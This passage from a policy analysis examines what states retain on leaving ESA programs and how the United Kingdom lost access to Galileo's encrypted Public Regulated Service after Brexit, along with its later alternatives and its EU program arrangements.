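If the estimate is exactly €1.2 billion, the state has no right to leave and must pay €120 million, which is more than it would pay to leave a more expensive program under a full-share Declaration. If inflation accounted for €60 million of the rise to €1.25 billion, the remaining overrun would be below the 20 percent threshold and the state would also have to stay. A participant that wants to leave can therefore save or lose tens of millions of euros depending on the size of the estimate and how much of the increase is attributed to inflation.

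A withdrawal from a program can also take effect much sooner than a withdrawal from ESA. It takes effect when the Council receives the remaining participants' report on how they will continue, so the withdrawing state has to wait for them to agree.

A state with no right to leave a program could still do so by denouncing the whole Convention, since that ends its part in every program. CERN's current rules prevent this during a program's minimum period, but ESA's do not. It is also doubtful that a full-share Declaration would bind such a state, because Annex III refers denunciations back to Article XXIV and its narrower debt rule. Few governments would give up the rest of ESA to save money on one satellite, so this option probably matters only to a state that already wants to leave ESA.

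### What the leaver keeps

Under Annex III, ESA owns everything that a program builds and all the equipment it buys, on the participants' behalf, so the state in the example does not own a tenth of a satellite for its €60 million. It does keep its acquired rights, and the rights that members have to begin with indicate what these might be.

The easiest case is technical data that the state already holds. A state that received a design before leaving can almost certainly keep using it. Article III allows member states and their companies to use, for their own purposes, the inventions and data that ESA discloses. ESA could object that a state that has left is no longer one of the "Member States" with this right, but if every right ended with membership, the promise in Article XXIV would have no effect.

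The leaver's right to data that ESA owned on the departure date but had not yet handed over is less certain. The leaver can argue that it gained this right as soon as ESA acquired the data. ESA can reply that it must disclose data only to current members. The leaver's argument seems somewhat better, but a sensible government would avoid the question by asking for the files during its notice period.

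A departing state almost certainly cannot claim improvements made after it leaves. Article XXIV protects rights acquired up to the departure date, and a state cannot have acquired rights in a design that did not yet exist. Annex III is more explicit about optional programs, providing that "no further right or obligation" arises from the part of the program a state has left. If ESA finds and corrects a fault in the old design a year later, nothing in these provisions requires it to tell the former participant.

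Products are the hardest case. Article IX obliges ESA to supply a program's products, at the buyer's expense, to "any Member State that has taken part in the funding". A state that has left the program but remains in ESA still meets that description. It has a good claim to a product that was complete when it left, but a weak claim to a version that the other states finished without it. A state that has left ESA altogether can probably insist only on orders it placed before leaving, because Article IX requires membership as well as funding. It can still argue that it earned the right to the products by paying, and that placing an order merely exercises that right.

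A state that leaves ESA loses any continuing services. Each use of ESA's facilities requires a new arrangement, so the only thing a former member might keep is an existing booking.

A right that survives withdrawal may still be hard to use, because the Council sets rules for authorizing transfers of ESA technology and products outside the members' territories. Once a state leaves, a company may need permission it did not need before to ship a part there. The Convention does not explain whether the surviving right or the transfer rules prevail. Its article on information also lacks ELDO's strict secrecy clause, which barred members from passing technical information to outsiders even after ELDO's dissolution. The article leaves such details to rules that the Council adopts.

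Some governments might also claim compensation for industrial work they never received. ESA aims to give each country a share of contracts that matches its share of contributions, and no member's minimum return can be set below 80 percent of that. If the state in the example had won only €20 million of work for its €60 million, it might want the difference. But ESA measures returns across all its programs and corrects them over several years, so a shortfall on the departure date seems closer to an unmet expectation than a debt. Italy made a similar complaint in 1968, when ELDO dropped a motor that Italian industry was to build. By bargaining while it was still a member, Italy got a conditional promise of comparable work on a French-German satellite.

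In its Blue Streak promise, Britain named former members as customers, gave a date and settled who would pay. Governments that needed continued supply in 1968 asked for those terms in writing, and a state leaving ESA would be wise to do the same under the provision for special agreements or joint obligations.

### Who would decide a dispute

If the Council cannot settle a dispute over the Convention, Article XVII lets either party take it to arbitration. Each party names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. The arbitrators decide by majority and may not abstain. Their award is final and cannot be appealed.

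That works for a state that has left an optional program, because it is still a member of ESA. It may not work for a state that has left the agency, because Article XVII covers disputes between member states, or between them and ESA, and does not mention former members. ESA's drafters knew ELDO's treaty, which did mention former members, so the agency can argue from the omission that a former member has no access to the tribunal.

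The former member could answer that the right to arbitrate is one of its acquired rights, at least for events before its departure. This is a reasonable argument, because disputes over debts and acquired rights will mostly arise after a state has left, when a tribunal open only to members would be useless. But the tribunal would have to accept this argument before it could hear the rest of the case. National courts offer little help, because ESA is immune from their jurisdiction unless its Council waives the immunity. The safest course would be to start arbitration before the notice period ends.

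### Whether anyone has left

No state has permanently left ESA. All 22 states on ESA's list of ratifications up to 2015, including Britain, are members today, and Slovenia is the 23rd. The dates also rule out a state leaving and returning by 2015, because it would have had to ratify again. The list would not show if a government gave notice and revoked it before it took effect, so that could have happened.

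Exits from optional programs are harder to count. A state that leaves one does not notify the French government, so the treaty record does not show it, and it is unclear whether any state has ever used the 20 percent rule. The two closest well-documented cases predate ESA. In 1969, Britain refused to join ELDO's new plan. A year earlier, the cost of two ESRO science satellites had at least doubled, and Italy, unhappy with its share of the work, was blocking the budget. ESRO's director general, Hermann Bondi, averted a crisis by proposing that only willing states pay for one of the satellites.

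## How the United Kingdom lost Galileo's secure signal

When Britain left the EU, it lost its right to Galileo's secure signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), although it had helped to fund Galileo since 2003 and a company in Britain was developing the signal's encryption.

### How the signal works

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites. The EU cannot check who is receiving Galileo's open signal, and an attacker can drown it out with noise (jamming) or broadcast a false signal that misleads the receiver (spoofing).

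Encryption makes the PRS hard to fake. The satellites also broadcast it on a range of frequencies, so it should keep working even if an adversary jams every other Galileo signal (Besch 2018, *A hitchhiker's guide to Galileo and Brexit*). Its intended users include police, border guards and civil protection agencies. Armed forces also want it, and by 2018 Britain was developing PRS receivers for its military platforms.

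A receiver needs secret keys to read the PRS. Each state that uses the PRS sets up a national office, its "competent PRS authority", which obtains the keys from the Galileo Security Monitoring Center and passes them to the people and organizations it has authorized. The state decides who may use the signal and for what, within common security standards. The office also sorts users into groups and sets each group's access rights. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in its *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) that this grouping limits the damage if one group fails to protect the system.

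The most sensitive part of a receiver is its security module, which handles the keys. A company needs approval from an EU security board to make receivers or modules, and the board can revoke that approval if the company breaks the rules. The Commission also wanted manufacturers to design receivers that a thief could not copy.

Under this system, the EU can end a country's access simply by withholding new keys. The EU does not have to recover any receivers, because they cannot keep reading the signal without those keys.

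Britain needed a national authority to use the PRS or make equipment for it, according to the UK government's *Competent PRS Authority impact assessment*, which put the net cost at about £5.1 million. In 2015 the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills told Parliament in an *Explanatory Memorandum on European Union Legislation* that the authority was in place and that Britain wished to be "an active participant in PRS". The government wrote the EU's access rules into British law in 2018 (*Guidance for applicants*), but by then the Commission had begun to exclude Britain.

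### The rule on outsiders

The access rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011). Article 3 gives every member state unlimited and uninterrupted access to the PRS anywhere in the world. A third country has no such right and must first conclude two agreements with the EU:

- A security of information agreement, under which the country protects classified information at least as well as member states must.
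- A PRS access agreement, which sets the terms on which the country may use the signal. It may allow the country's companies to make receivers, but not security modules.

The EU may export PRS equipment and technology only under such agreements, or under a separate arrangement with a country that hosts a Galileo reference station. Hosting a station does not by itself make a third country a PRS participant. This weakened one of Britain's bargaining points, its hosting of Galileo sensor stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island.

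The Decision has no provision for former member states. It gives no credit for past payments and has no counterpart to the acquired rights that a state keeps when it leaves ESA. Legally, Britain would therefore have the same claim to the PRS on leaving the EU as a country that had never paid toward Galileo.

### Whether Britain had backed the rule

Michel Barnier, the EU's chief Brexit negotiator, repeatedly pointed out that Britain had helped to make these rules. In *The Future Of The EU Foreign, Security And Defence Policy Post Brexit*, a speech in Brussels on 14 May 2018, he said the members had adopted them "together by unanimity with the UK as a member".

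He was right in substance, although the procedure did not require unanimity. The Decision went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member governments, can act by a qualified majority. The Council gave its final approval without discussion on 10 October 2011, at a meeting of environment ministers that two British ministers attended. The press release on the *3118th Council meeting* (2011) does not list votes by country.

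The better evidence is a Council of the European Union report from that March, *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which records that the member states had agreed on a compromise text. The text already contained the requirement for two agreements and the ban on outsiders making security modules. Britain, Denmark and France each had a parliamentary scrutiny reservation, which means that their parliaments were still examining the proposal, not that the governments objected to its content. A House of Commons committee debated and cleared the proposal on 21 March 2011, and the House of Lords committee cleared it on 30 March.

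The member states' governments also supported the ban. In 2010 the Commission had proposed keeping the manufacture of both receivers and modules inside the member states. The governments relaxed this rule for receivers but kept it for modules. The EU then negotiated a final version with the European Parliament, which passed it by 556 votes to 71, according to the Parliament's summary, *Global navigation satellite system (GNSS)* (2011).

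Britain also accepted a 2015 Commission decision that favored the EU over outsiders. The Commission chose not to publish the detailed security standards for the PRS, partly because some details "could prejudice third country negotiations". The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills reported that the British government had been consulted and was content.

But in 2018 the Commission wanted to keep Britain out of the design and development of the PRS, as well as the manufacture of security modules. The preamble to the Decision excludes outsiders from "particularly security-sensitive matters such as the manufacturing of security modules". The words "such as" mean the exclusion could also cover design, but they do not settle the point. Britain had clearly agreed to the ban on making modules, but it was less clear that it had agreed to stay out of design and development.

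In April 2018, the House of Commons' European Scrutiny Committee concluded that the EU could exclude Britain from the PRS, according to European Sources Online's *UK can be excluded from Galileo Public Regulated Service* (2018).

### The Commission's warning and the lost contracts

The dispute began on 24 January 2018, when Alexander Italianer, the Commission's secretary-general, wrote to Britain's ambassador to the EU about discussions of how Galileo and the PRS would develop after 2019. He suggested that British involvement in these discussions "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. The quotation comes from the UK government's reply, its *Technical Note* of 24 May 2018. The government objected that the wording implied a lack of trust and pointed out that the two sides had already agreed to keep protecting each other's classified information after Brexit.

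The Commission's caution makes more sense for designs than for the signal. The EU could stop sending keys on the day Britain left, but British officials would still know what they had learned about the next generation of satellites. Even so, the early exclusion was harsh by the standards of ESA, where a member that is leaving keeps its vote until the day it leaves. Britain lost access to Galileo's security plans about fourteen months before its planned departure in March 2019, and two years before it actually left.

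The Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on Britain's exit, put a similar exclusion into law. It generally treated Britain as a member state during a transition period, which ran from February to December 2020. Article 127, numbered 122 in the March 2018 draft, made an exception for programs that would continue after the transition, if taking part would give Britain security-related sensitive information reserved for member states. ESPI, a European space policy research institute, identifies this article as the basis for Britain's exclusion from both the PRS and the EU's own space agency.

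By April 2018 the EU had also moved the security monitoring center's back-up site from Swanwick, near Southampton, to Spain. RUSI's *Brexit in Space* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the move was a "consequence of the UK withdrawal from the EU". By moving the site while Britain was still a member, the EU avoided the kind of property dispute that ESA's rules for departing host states are meant to settle. Britain later offered to keep Swanwick open as an extra back-up to the sites in France and Spain.

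Companies lost work before Brexit too. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British subsidiary of Airbus, made Galileo's navigation electronics, and the British branch of the Canadian firm CGI was developing the PRS encryption. Before the next round of satellite contracts, the EU added a clause that let it cancel a contract without penalty if the supplier was no longer based in a member state. British firms could still bid in theory, but Besch judged that the clause effectively stopped them from winning. Bidders also had to plan how they would move the work if they won.

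Airbus chose to move its British work on Galileo. Colin Paynter, who ran the company's British space and defense business, told a House of Commons committee on 9 May 2018 that bids for work after March 2019 had to come from firms in the remaining 27 EU states. *Galileo* (Horten, 2018) quotes him as saying that Airbus would transfer all of the British work to its factories in France and Germany on the first day of the contract.

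Britain asked unsuccessfully for the new satellite order to be postponed. In June 2018 the EU's member states authorized ESA, which buys the satellites on the EU's behalf, to exclude British firms from the order. Guto Bebb, a British defense minister, told a House of Commons committee that the decision was disappointing and threw "into some doubt" Britain's ability to change the outcome. Some officials in Paris and Berlin were also unhappy with the Commission. According to the Centre for European Reform's *Moving on after Galileo*, they objected much more to how independently the Commission had acted than to its strict position.

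### What each side wanted

In the *Technical Note*, Britain accepted that some rights should belong only to member states. It would not attend meetings on matters other than security, sit on the body that evaluates cryptographic products, or have a general power to restrict the service. In return for nearly everything to do with the PRS, it offered to help pay for building and running Galileo, follow the EU's security and export rules, and keep hosting the sensor stations.

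Barnier replied for the EU that the rules would not stop Britain from using the encrypted signal once the two sides had made the necessary agreements, but that Britain could not take part in developing the signal's security-sensitive parts. In June 2018 the Commission showed the member states slides that marked the forbidden items in red. According to Horten, the slides described Britain's demands as going "beyond standard third-country status".

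| | Britain's request, May 2018 | The EU's position, May and June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the PRS | Guaranteed and unrestricted, as for a member state | Open to negotiation, with a security agreement and an access agreement |
| Making receivers | Yes, with the right to export them to authorized states | Possible under a specific agreement |
| Making security modules | Yes, with a second evaluation by a qualified authority | No |
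| Designing and developing the PRS | Yes, with access to all the information needed to check the system | No, reserved for member states |
| Other Galileo contracts | Free to compete for all of them | Some, in a limited role |
| Meetings | A place in the security meetings | Observer status in the space agencies, with no power to decide |

Britain could therefore have sought an agreement to use the PRS. But the EU would not let it keep helping to build the system, and Britain refused to be only a user. The government also had a practical reason to doubt the offer, because Norway, which helped fund Galileo and already had a security agreement with the EU, was still waiting for access.

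David Davis, Britain's Brexit secretary, argued that the two sides should look beyond existing precedents on security. PoliticsHome's *David Davis warns lives could be at risk after Brexit* reports him saying there was "no legal or operational reason" why they could not reach an agreement. For Galileo this was only partly true. The Decision ruled out any access agreement that let a third country make security modules, so the EU would have had to amend it to give Britain what it wanted. The EU could have done so, since the Decision is ordinary legislation, but only if both the member states and the European Parliament agreed.

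### The billion euros, and what Britain had paid

In the *Technical Note*, Britain warned that excluding its companies from security-related work could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the program up to €1 billion more. Britain made this forecast of harm to the EU while trying to change the EU's mind. Paul Verhoef, ESA's director of satellite navigation, also warned of delays, which gives that part of the claim some independent support. The €1 billion figure is easy to confuse with a different claim of about a billion that appeared on the same day.

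The other claim was for repayment. European Sources Online lists a BBC headline of 24 May 2018 saying that Britain wanted £1 billion back if the EU shut it out. But the note itself gave no sum, and proposed only that if the EU restricted Britain's future access, Britain's past contribution to the space assets "should be discussed".

Nobody has published an exact figure for what Britain paid, and there may not be one, because Britain paid for Galileo through its general contribution to the EU budget. Industry representatives cited by Besch estimated that Britain had funded about 12 percent of Galileo's annual budget since 2003. Besch puts the program's total cost up to 2020 at €10 billion, which would make Britain's share about €1.2 billion. That is close to the £1 billion in the headline, which was worth about €1.1 billion at the time.

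The same representatives estimated that British companies had won about 15 percent of the contracts. If both percentages apply to the same total, the companies received about €1.5 billion, or €300 million more than Britain paid in. The totals may differ, since not all of Galileo's budget was spent on contracts. The contracts weaken the complaint that Britain paid for Galileo and got nothing back, although the money paid companies for work and was not a refund to the government.

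Britain's legal case for repayment was weak. In December 2017 the two sides had agreed in a joint report that the EU's space assets were "not part of the financial settlement". Britain argued in the note that it had accepted this only because it expected to keep full access. The passages it quoted do not contain that condition. In one of them, Britain was promised that it could keep taking part in EU programs, but only those in the budget period that ended in 2020.

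Britain also had little reason to press for repayment. The Centre for European Reform saw "little chance" that the EU would pay, and thought Britain was wary of reopening talks on the wider exit bill, in which it might have lost more than it gained. Politico reported that same week, in a headline also listed by European Sources Online, that the EU would not reimburse the money, and there is no sign that it ever did.

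### Why staying in ESA did not help

Britain lost access to Galileo's secure signal even though it remained a member of ESA, which was building the system. Witnesses told the UK Parliament after Brexit that Britain was still the agency's fourth-largest contributor, behind France, Germany and Italy. About three-quarters of Britain's public spending on space went through ESA.

But ESA does not own Galileo. *Galileo*, a British government case study, describes the Commission as the owner and ESA as the authority for technical design and procurement. The EU decides who may compete for the contracts it pays for. ESPI put the EU's share of ESA's overall budget at around a third in the period before Brexit took effect. A law that the Commission proposed in June 2018 would make the EU the owner of all of Galileo's tangible and intangible assets and deny third countries any power of decision over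 the program.

ESA members' rights to the agency's data and products do not extend to the PRS, because ESA has no PRS access of its own to pass on to them. Under the Decision, ESA may have PRS technology and receivers "strictly for the purposes of research, development and infrastructure roll-out", on terms it arranges with the Commission.

Britain also could not block the budget, as it had been able to do at ELDO in the 1960s, because the EU funded Galileo. Besch reports that some in the Commission worried that Britain might use its position in ESA to slow the work. They were prepared to move Galileo's procurement from ESA to the EU if it did. Obstruction would therefore have damaged ESA, where Britain still had a vote, and probably would not have brought Britain any closer to gaining access to the PRS.

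### The same fear on both sides

The EU mainly argued that it should not depend on an outsider again for an essential part of the system. It had built Galileo partly because European armed forces relied on GPS, which the American military controls and could restrict. If a British company made Galileo's security modules, a future British government might stop the supply or pass on what its companies knew. The Commission argued that closer British involvement would turn an EU project into an EU-UK project.

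A flaw in the security of the PRS would also affect every country that used it. The Decision treats the PRS as the joint responsibility of the member states because one user's breach can affect others. Member states must obey EU law and accept EU audits of their PRS authorities. Britain offered to follow the same security rules by agreement, but after Brexit the EU would have had weaker means of enforcing them.

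Britain based its case partly on the work of its companies, which had designed satellite payloads, ground systems and PRS software. It argued that others could not easily replace them. This is a good argument about cost and delay, but it does not show that Britain had a right to stay. The argument was also risky, because the more the EU needed British expertise, the more reason it had to end that dependence.

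The argument from shared defense was stronger. British and European forces train, fight and develop weapons together. If they used different encrypted signals, they would find it harder to agree on operating procedures and would have to fit joint equipment with more kinds of receiver. Besch agreed with Britain on this point, calling it "short-sighted" for the EU to treat strategic autonomy as autonomy from British industry, since Britain would remain a democracy with almost identical security interests. She also noted that commercial interests were involved, because the French company Thales was trying to buy CGI's expertise in Britain to bid for the PRS contracts.

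Britain refused to be a mere user of the PRS because it feared dependence. It explained in the *Technical Note* that it could not rely on the PRS to guide weapons unless it could check for itself that the system was sound. Even a temporary gap in its involvement, during which it could neither make components nor inspect those made by other countries, would be an "irreparable security risk". The EU refused to rely on British modules for much the same reason. Neither side would trust a critical military system that the other controlled, though each thought the other should.

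Some of Britain's demands followed from this concern more clearly than others. To check the system, Britain needed design information and a place in the security meetings. It did not obviously need its companies to make security modules for the EU's forces, which would have made the EU depend on Britain. Making modules only for British forces would have avoided this, although Britain would still have had to learn how the EU's encryption worked. The ban in the Decision covers both kinds of module. Britain asked for much more than inspection rights and modules for its own forces, and the EU offered much less, but a deal limited to those two things might have met each side's main worry.

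British ministers' threats to stop technology transfers to the EU and build a rival satellite system did not help. Besch thought they would suggest to EU hardliners that Britain was less committed to European security than it claimed. Many in Brussels also remembered that Britain had originally opposed Galileo.

### The end of the talks and the final terms

On 30 November 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain would no longer seek access to the secure parts of Galileo and would look for its own alternatives, according to *UK to explore alternatives to the EU's Galileo system*, published by ADS, the British aerospace industry's trade body.

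The trade agreement the two sides concluded in December 2020 did not change this outcome. According to Agence Europe's *United Kingdom will no longer participate in European Galileo and EGNOS programmes*, people in Britain kept the open signal, and British companies and researchers could still build services that use it. The government lost access to the PRS, and companies based in Britain could no longer win new EU contracts for satellite navigation. One source told the agency that these companies might even have trouble finishing their existing contracts.

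On 25 June 2021, British users also lost the safety-of-life service of EGNOS, an EU system that makes satellite navigation more accurate and reliable. Aircraft use this service, which was little discussed during the dispute, mainly when they approach an airport.

The agreement did let Britain keep using the EU's service for tracking satellites and debris in orbit, but gave it no role in developing the service. According to ESPI, British access ended a year later, on 1 January 2022, with the protocol that was to govern the service still awaiting adoption.

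## What Britain did without the secure signal, and how outsiders get access

Britain first considered building its own satellite navigation system. In August 2018, during its talks with the EU, the government set aside £92 million for an 18-month design study. Estimates of the full cost ran from £3 billion to £5 billion, several times what Britain had paid toward Galileo as a member. The government dropped the plan in September 2020 because of the cost, according to the Centre for European Reform's *EU-UK relations* (2026).

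Building a navigation system for one country costs only a little less than building one for many. The satellites circle the whole Earth, so Britain would have needed about as many as the EU for continuous coverage. Britain had paid roughly an eighth of the cost of the EU's system as a member, but would have had to pay the whole cost of its own.

In 2020 the government also put £400 million into OneWeb, a satellite communications company that some commentators hoped could provide navigation as well. OneWeb merged with the French operator Eutelsat in 2022. CER notes that Britain now owns 11 percent of Eutelsat, which belongs to the consortium building IRIS², the EU's planned network for secure communications. Britain has not joined the IRIS² program itself.

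British forces still rely on the American military's GPS for an encrypted signal. In CER's view, exclusion from Galileo has made Britain more dependent on the United States. The PRS would have been a backup if the Americans restricted GPS or an enemy disrupted it.

So far Britain has mostly lost a future service, because the PRS is late. In June 2025 the trade publication Space Intel Report expected the service to become operational that year, but in February 2026 the Commission still expected the signal's accreditation "soon", according to headlines in *Galileo PRS*, the publication's list of its coverage. In July 2026 the PRS was approaching initial operating capability, the stage at which an operator first declares a service ready for regular use, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services*. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, had just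 reorganized its staff to support the service day and night.

### Clocks and ground transmitters

The British government has since turned to backups that work without navigation satellites. The UK Government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026), published in September with more than £7.8 billion of funding up to 2029/30, has a chapter on navigation and timing. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, reprinted much of it. The main sums in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) are these:

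| Investment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Timing Centre | £248 million | Supply accurate time from the ground |
| eLoran | £71 million | Give position and time by ground-based radio |
| Quantum navigation and sensing | £205 million | Research on new instruments |
| ESA navigation programs | £59 million | Develop technology and help British companies sell it |

Together they come to £583 million, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for a British constellation. Only part of that, if any, is due to losing the PRS, because Britain would have had good reason to build backups even if it had stayed. Jamming, technical faults and solar storms can disrupt any satellite system, so EU members run the same risk. The government estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost Britain £1.4 billion in a day and £7.64 billion in a week.

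The timing center matters because telephone networks and stock exchanges rely on navigation satellites for the time. eLoran transmitters send strong low-frequency radio signals, and a receiver works out its position by comparing when they arrive. The transmitters must keep the same time for this to work, so a project called TOUCAN will synchronize them with the timing center through a satellite. The government wants that link running by 2030.

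The government also plans portable eLoran transmitters that it can send to conflict zones. These would help forces nearby, but they would not provide the worldwide encrypted signal that the PRS is meant to provide. By 2030 the government also wants concept studies of a global timing service and of a system that combines eLoran with satellites. Any decision to build new British navigation satellites would presumably come after those studies.

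Civilian users are getting some of the protection against false signals that once distinguished the PRS. Galileo's open signal already lets a receiver check that the navigation message is genuine. On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast a new encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) describes this as the first real-world use of an upcoming civilian service. But authentication does not prevent jamming, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want the PRS.

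### No replacement for EGNOS

British aviation lost the EGNOS safety-of-life service in June 2021, and Britain has not replaced it. The service helps most at smaller airports that lack equipment for landing in poor visibility. Large airports usually have such equipment, so they lost much less.

EGNOS is a civilian service, so secrecy does not explain this gap as it does with the PRS. Britain hosts two of its ground stations. The previous government nonetheless explored a purely British replacement, and its successor did not drop the idea, although CER thinks a British system would probably cost many times as much as an association agreement with the EU. In September 2026, more than five years after the cutoff, the government was still assessing its options for improving the accuracy and reliability of satellite signals.

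### The return to Copernicus

Britain did rejoin Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation program, in January 2024. After Brexit it had been only an observer, receiving low-resolution images that were good enough for monitoring the climate but not for defense.

The trade agreement of December 2020 provided for Britain to join Copernicus and Horizon Europe, the EU's research program. The EU held up Britain's entry to both during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, which the two sides settled in 2023. The return was then fairly simple because they did not need a new legal arrangement or a new way of setting the price.

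Under the trade agreement, Britain pays for an EU program in proportion to its GDP relative to the EU's, plus a fee of 4 percent of that amount. If a program costs €1 billion in a year and Britain's GDP is 18 percent of the EU's, Britain pays €180 million plus a fee of €7.2 million. EU members fund the budget roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, so Britain pays at about the same rate as they do, plus the fee, but has no vote. In 2023 the Commission estimated that Britain would pay an average of about €154 million a year for Copernicus.

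These were harder terms than CERN gave Spain, which rejoined in 1983 as a voting member at a reduced rate. But the formula leaves some room for bargaining. In December 2025 Britain agreed to pay £570 million to join Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange program, for the 2027-28 academic year. The British government said this was 30 percent less than the formula would have required.

In December 2025, British and EU officials reviewed the first two years of the Copernicus arrangement. According to the European Commission's minutes, *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes*, Britain now receives Copernicus products on land, the sea, the atmosphere and climate change. It also has full access to the emergency service, which maps disasters and issues early warnings. British companies may bid for contracts, and British officials attend the program's governing bodies as observers.

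British officials were less happy about the contracts. They said that industrial participation was limited compared with British ambitions, and asked for better data on it and more notice of future purchases. The EU side replied that bringing Britain into a program with large, long-term investments takes time. Horizon Europe has had a similar problem. By the end of 2025, British participation had not recovered to its 2014 to 2020 average, and the British officials partly blamed the uncertainty of Britain's three years outside the program.

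The arrangement also ends with the current EU budget in 2027, and Britain will have to negotiate again for the budget of 2028 to 2034. Formal talks on joining a program in that period cannot start until the EU has passed the law creating the program. At the December meeting, British officials were already asking what the next round would cost.

The Copernicus deal did not include Galileo, and the two sides had never settled their dispute over the PRS. Britain had less need to inspect how Copernicus worked than to inspect a signal that would guide its weapons, since a government can compare a satellite image with images from other sources. Britain would also have gained little from joining the rest of Galileo because it already had the open signal. The main benefits would have been the right to bid for contracts and perhaps a say as an observer.

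### How far other countries have got with the PRS

A country outside the EU needs two agreements, one on classified information and one on PRS access. The member states' governments must first authorize the Commission to negotiate them.

This can take years even when nobody objects. Britain and the EU began negotiating an agreement on competition cases in 2023 and finished in October 2024. The EU's governments did not authorize signing it until November 2025, and it had still not been ratified in February 2026. Talks about military encryption are unlikely to go faster.

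Britain's agreement on exchanging classified information took effect alongside the trade agreement and should meet the first of the two requirements, but Britain has no PRS access agreement.

*UK–EU Space Co-operation for European Strategic Autonomy*, a University of Leicester policy brief, presents "Norway's model" as proof that non-members can gain access to the PRS by accepting security rules and paying. The brief cites no source for this, and Norway was still waiting for access in 2018. Norway may have received access since then, but the brief is not good evidence that it has.

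Norway has made progress on communications. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, announced in *EU boosts space cooperation with Norway and Iceland with Secure Connectivity Agreement* that the two countries had signed an agreement to join IRIS² and GOVSATCOM, the EU's existing secure communications service. Neither is a navigation service, so the agreement does not show that Norway can use the PRS. For now, Norway is a better model for joining the EU's communications programs than for gaining access to the PRS.

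**The United States** was also discussing PRS access with the EU at the time of the Brexit dispute. It is unclear whether those talks produced a result. The Americans need the PRS less than other outsiders do because they have their own encrypted signal.

**Ukraine** has political support for access to the PRS but no known agreement. Space Intel Report wrote in April 2025 that the EU's white paper on defense favored giving Ukraine access, but a white paper only sets out policy. By June 2025 the EU had also invited Ukraine to join Copernicus and GOVSATCOM.

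Accounts of Canada's position conflict. The news site Tech Times reported that Canada and the EU had opened formal negotiations on access to Galileo services, including the PRS, at their summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026. RNTF's repost of the article, *Canada Opens Formal Talks on Galileo Access as Arctic GPS Accuracy Degrades* (2026), adds a correction from an unnamed "authoritative colleague in Canada", who denied that this was a PRS collaboration. The colleague said the work concerns geodesy, the precise measurement of the Earth, and includes Galileo's high-accuracy service and new Galileo ground stations in Canada.

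Both accounts could be partly right if the two governments agreed on the technical work now and left the PRS for later talks. On either account, Canada does not yet have access.

### What Britain and the EU have agreed since 2025

Relations between Britain and the EU have improved a good deal since the Galileo dispute. In May 2025 they signed a Security and Defence Partnership that lists 21 areas of cooperation, including space security. The space commitments are modest. The two sides will hold regular exchanges on threats and policy, work together in international bodies and promote responsible behavior in space. These commitments do not give Britain the PRS or open talks about it. The journalist Peter de Selding reported in *EU-UK summit calls for security/military space cooperation* that the summit produced no specific agreements on combining the two sides' space investments.

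That July, Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for defense and space, indicated that he would not oppose Britain joining IRIS². Joining would give Britain secure communications but not the PRS.

Galileo was not among the main results of the second summit, held in Brussels on 20 November 2026. The first 17 paragraphs of the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) cover Ukraine, NATO and the security partnership without mentioning Galileo or any other space program. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists separate government explainers on food rules, carbon markets and a youth scheme, but none on space. Edwicker's *FAQ* (2026), written for the campaign group Best for Britain, describes six outcomes, none of which concerns space.

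The University of Leicester brief recommends that Britain formally negotiate access to the PRS and accept EU security oversight in return. Britain would then have to accept the user's role it rejected in 2018, unless the EU agreed to let it inspect parts of the system. The case for accepting that role will be stronger once the PRS is fully working and European forces depend on it.

### Former members compared with other outsiders

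Past membership gives Britain no legal advantage over Canada in seeking the PRS, and the Commission also opposes giving Britain special treatment on payments. In preparing talks on Britain's return to the EU electricity market, it held that Britain should not get better terms than Switzerland or the non-EU countries in the single market, such as Norway, all of which pay toward the EU's poorer regions. The British government has said it will pay for specific programs but will not make a general contribution to the EU budget.

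A former member has some practical advantages. Britain had set up a PRS authority by 2015, and its companies helped design the system. Its security record also helps. After reviewing British safeguards, the EU let British organizations take part in Horizon Europe research that it restricts for security reasons. The EU can therefore admit an outsider to sensitive work case by case, although British officials complained that the reviews finish too late for partners to be sure whether British teams will be eligible.

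But old disputes with EU members can also delay a former member's access. In 2022 the EU agreed in principle that Britain could join a project to help armed forces move across Europe. The detailed talks then stalled because Spain wanted a border agreement on Gibraltar first, whereas Canada has no such dispute with an EU member.

The clearest comparison comes from SAFE, a €150 billion EU loan program for buying defense equipment. In 2025 Britain and Canada both tried to join on better terms than other outsiders. The EU asked Britain for €6.7 billion up front, almost a tenth of Britain's annual defense budget, and Canada for €10 million. Britain raised its offer from €75 million to between €200 million and €300 million before the talks failed in November.

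The gap between the fees the EU asked of Britain and Canada is smaller than it looks, because Canada must pay more later if its companies do well. The EU said it based the fees on what each country stood to gain, and Britain has a large defense industry and long-standing ties to European firms. CER also points to France, which pressed for a defense industry that did not depend on outsiders. Past EU membership did not get Britain a discount, though it may not have raised the price either. As of February 2026, British suppliers had to compete with those of other outside countries for at most 35 percent of the value of any equipment bought with the loans, a limit that did not apply to Canadian firms.

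## CERN ends its cooperation with Russia

CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia on 30 November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Russia was never a member of CERN, and its scientists worked there under this agreement. The two sides had signed their first agreement in 1967, according to CERN's *Russian Federation* (2024). Russia became an observer in 1991 and later contributed to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator.

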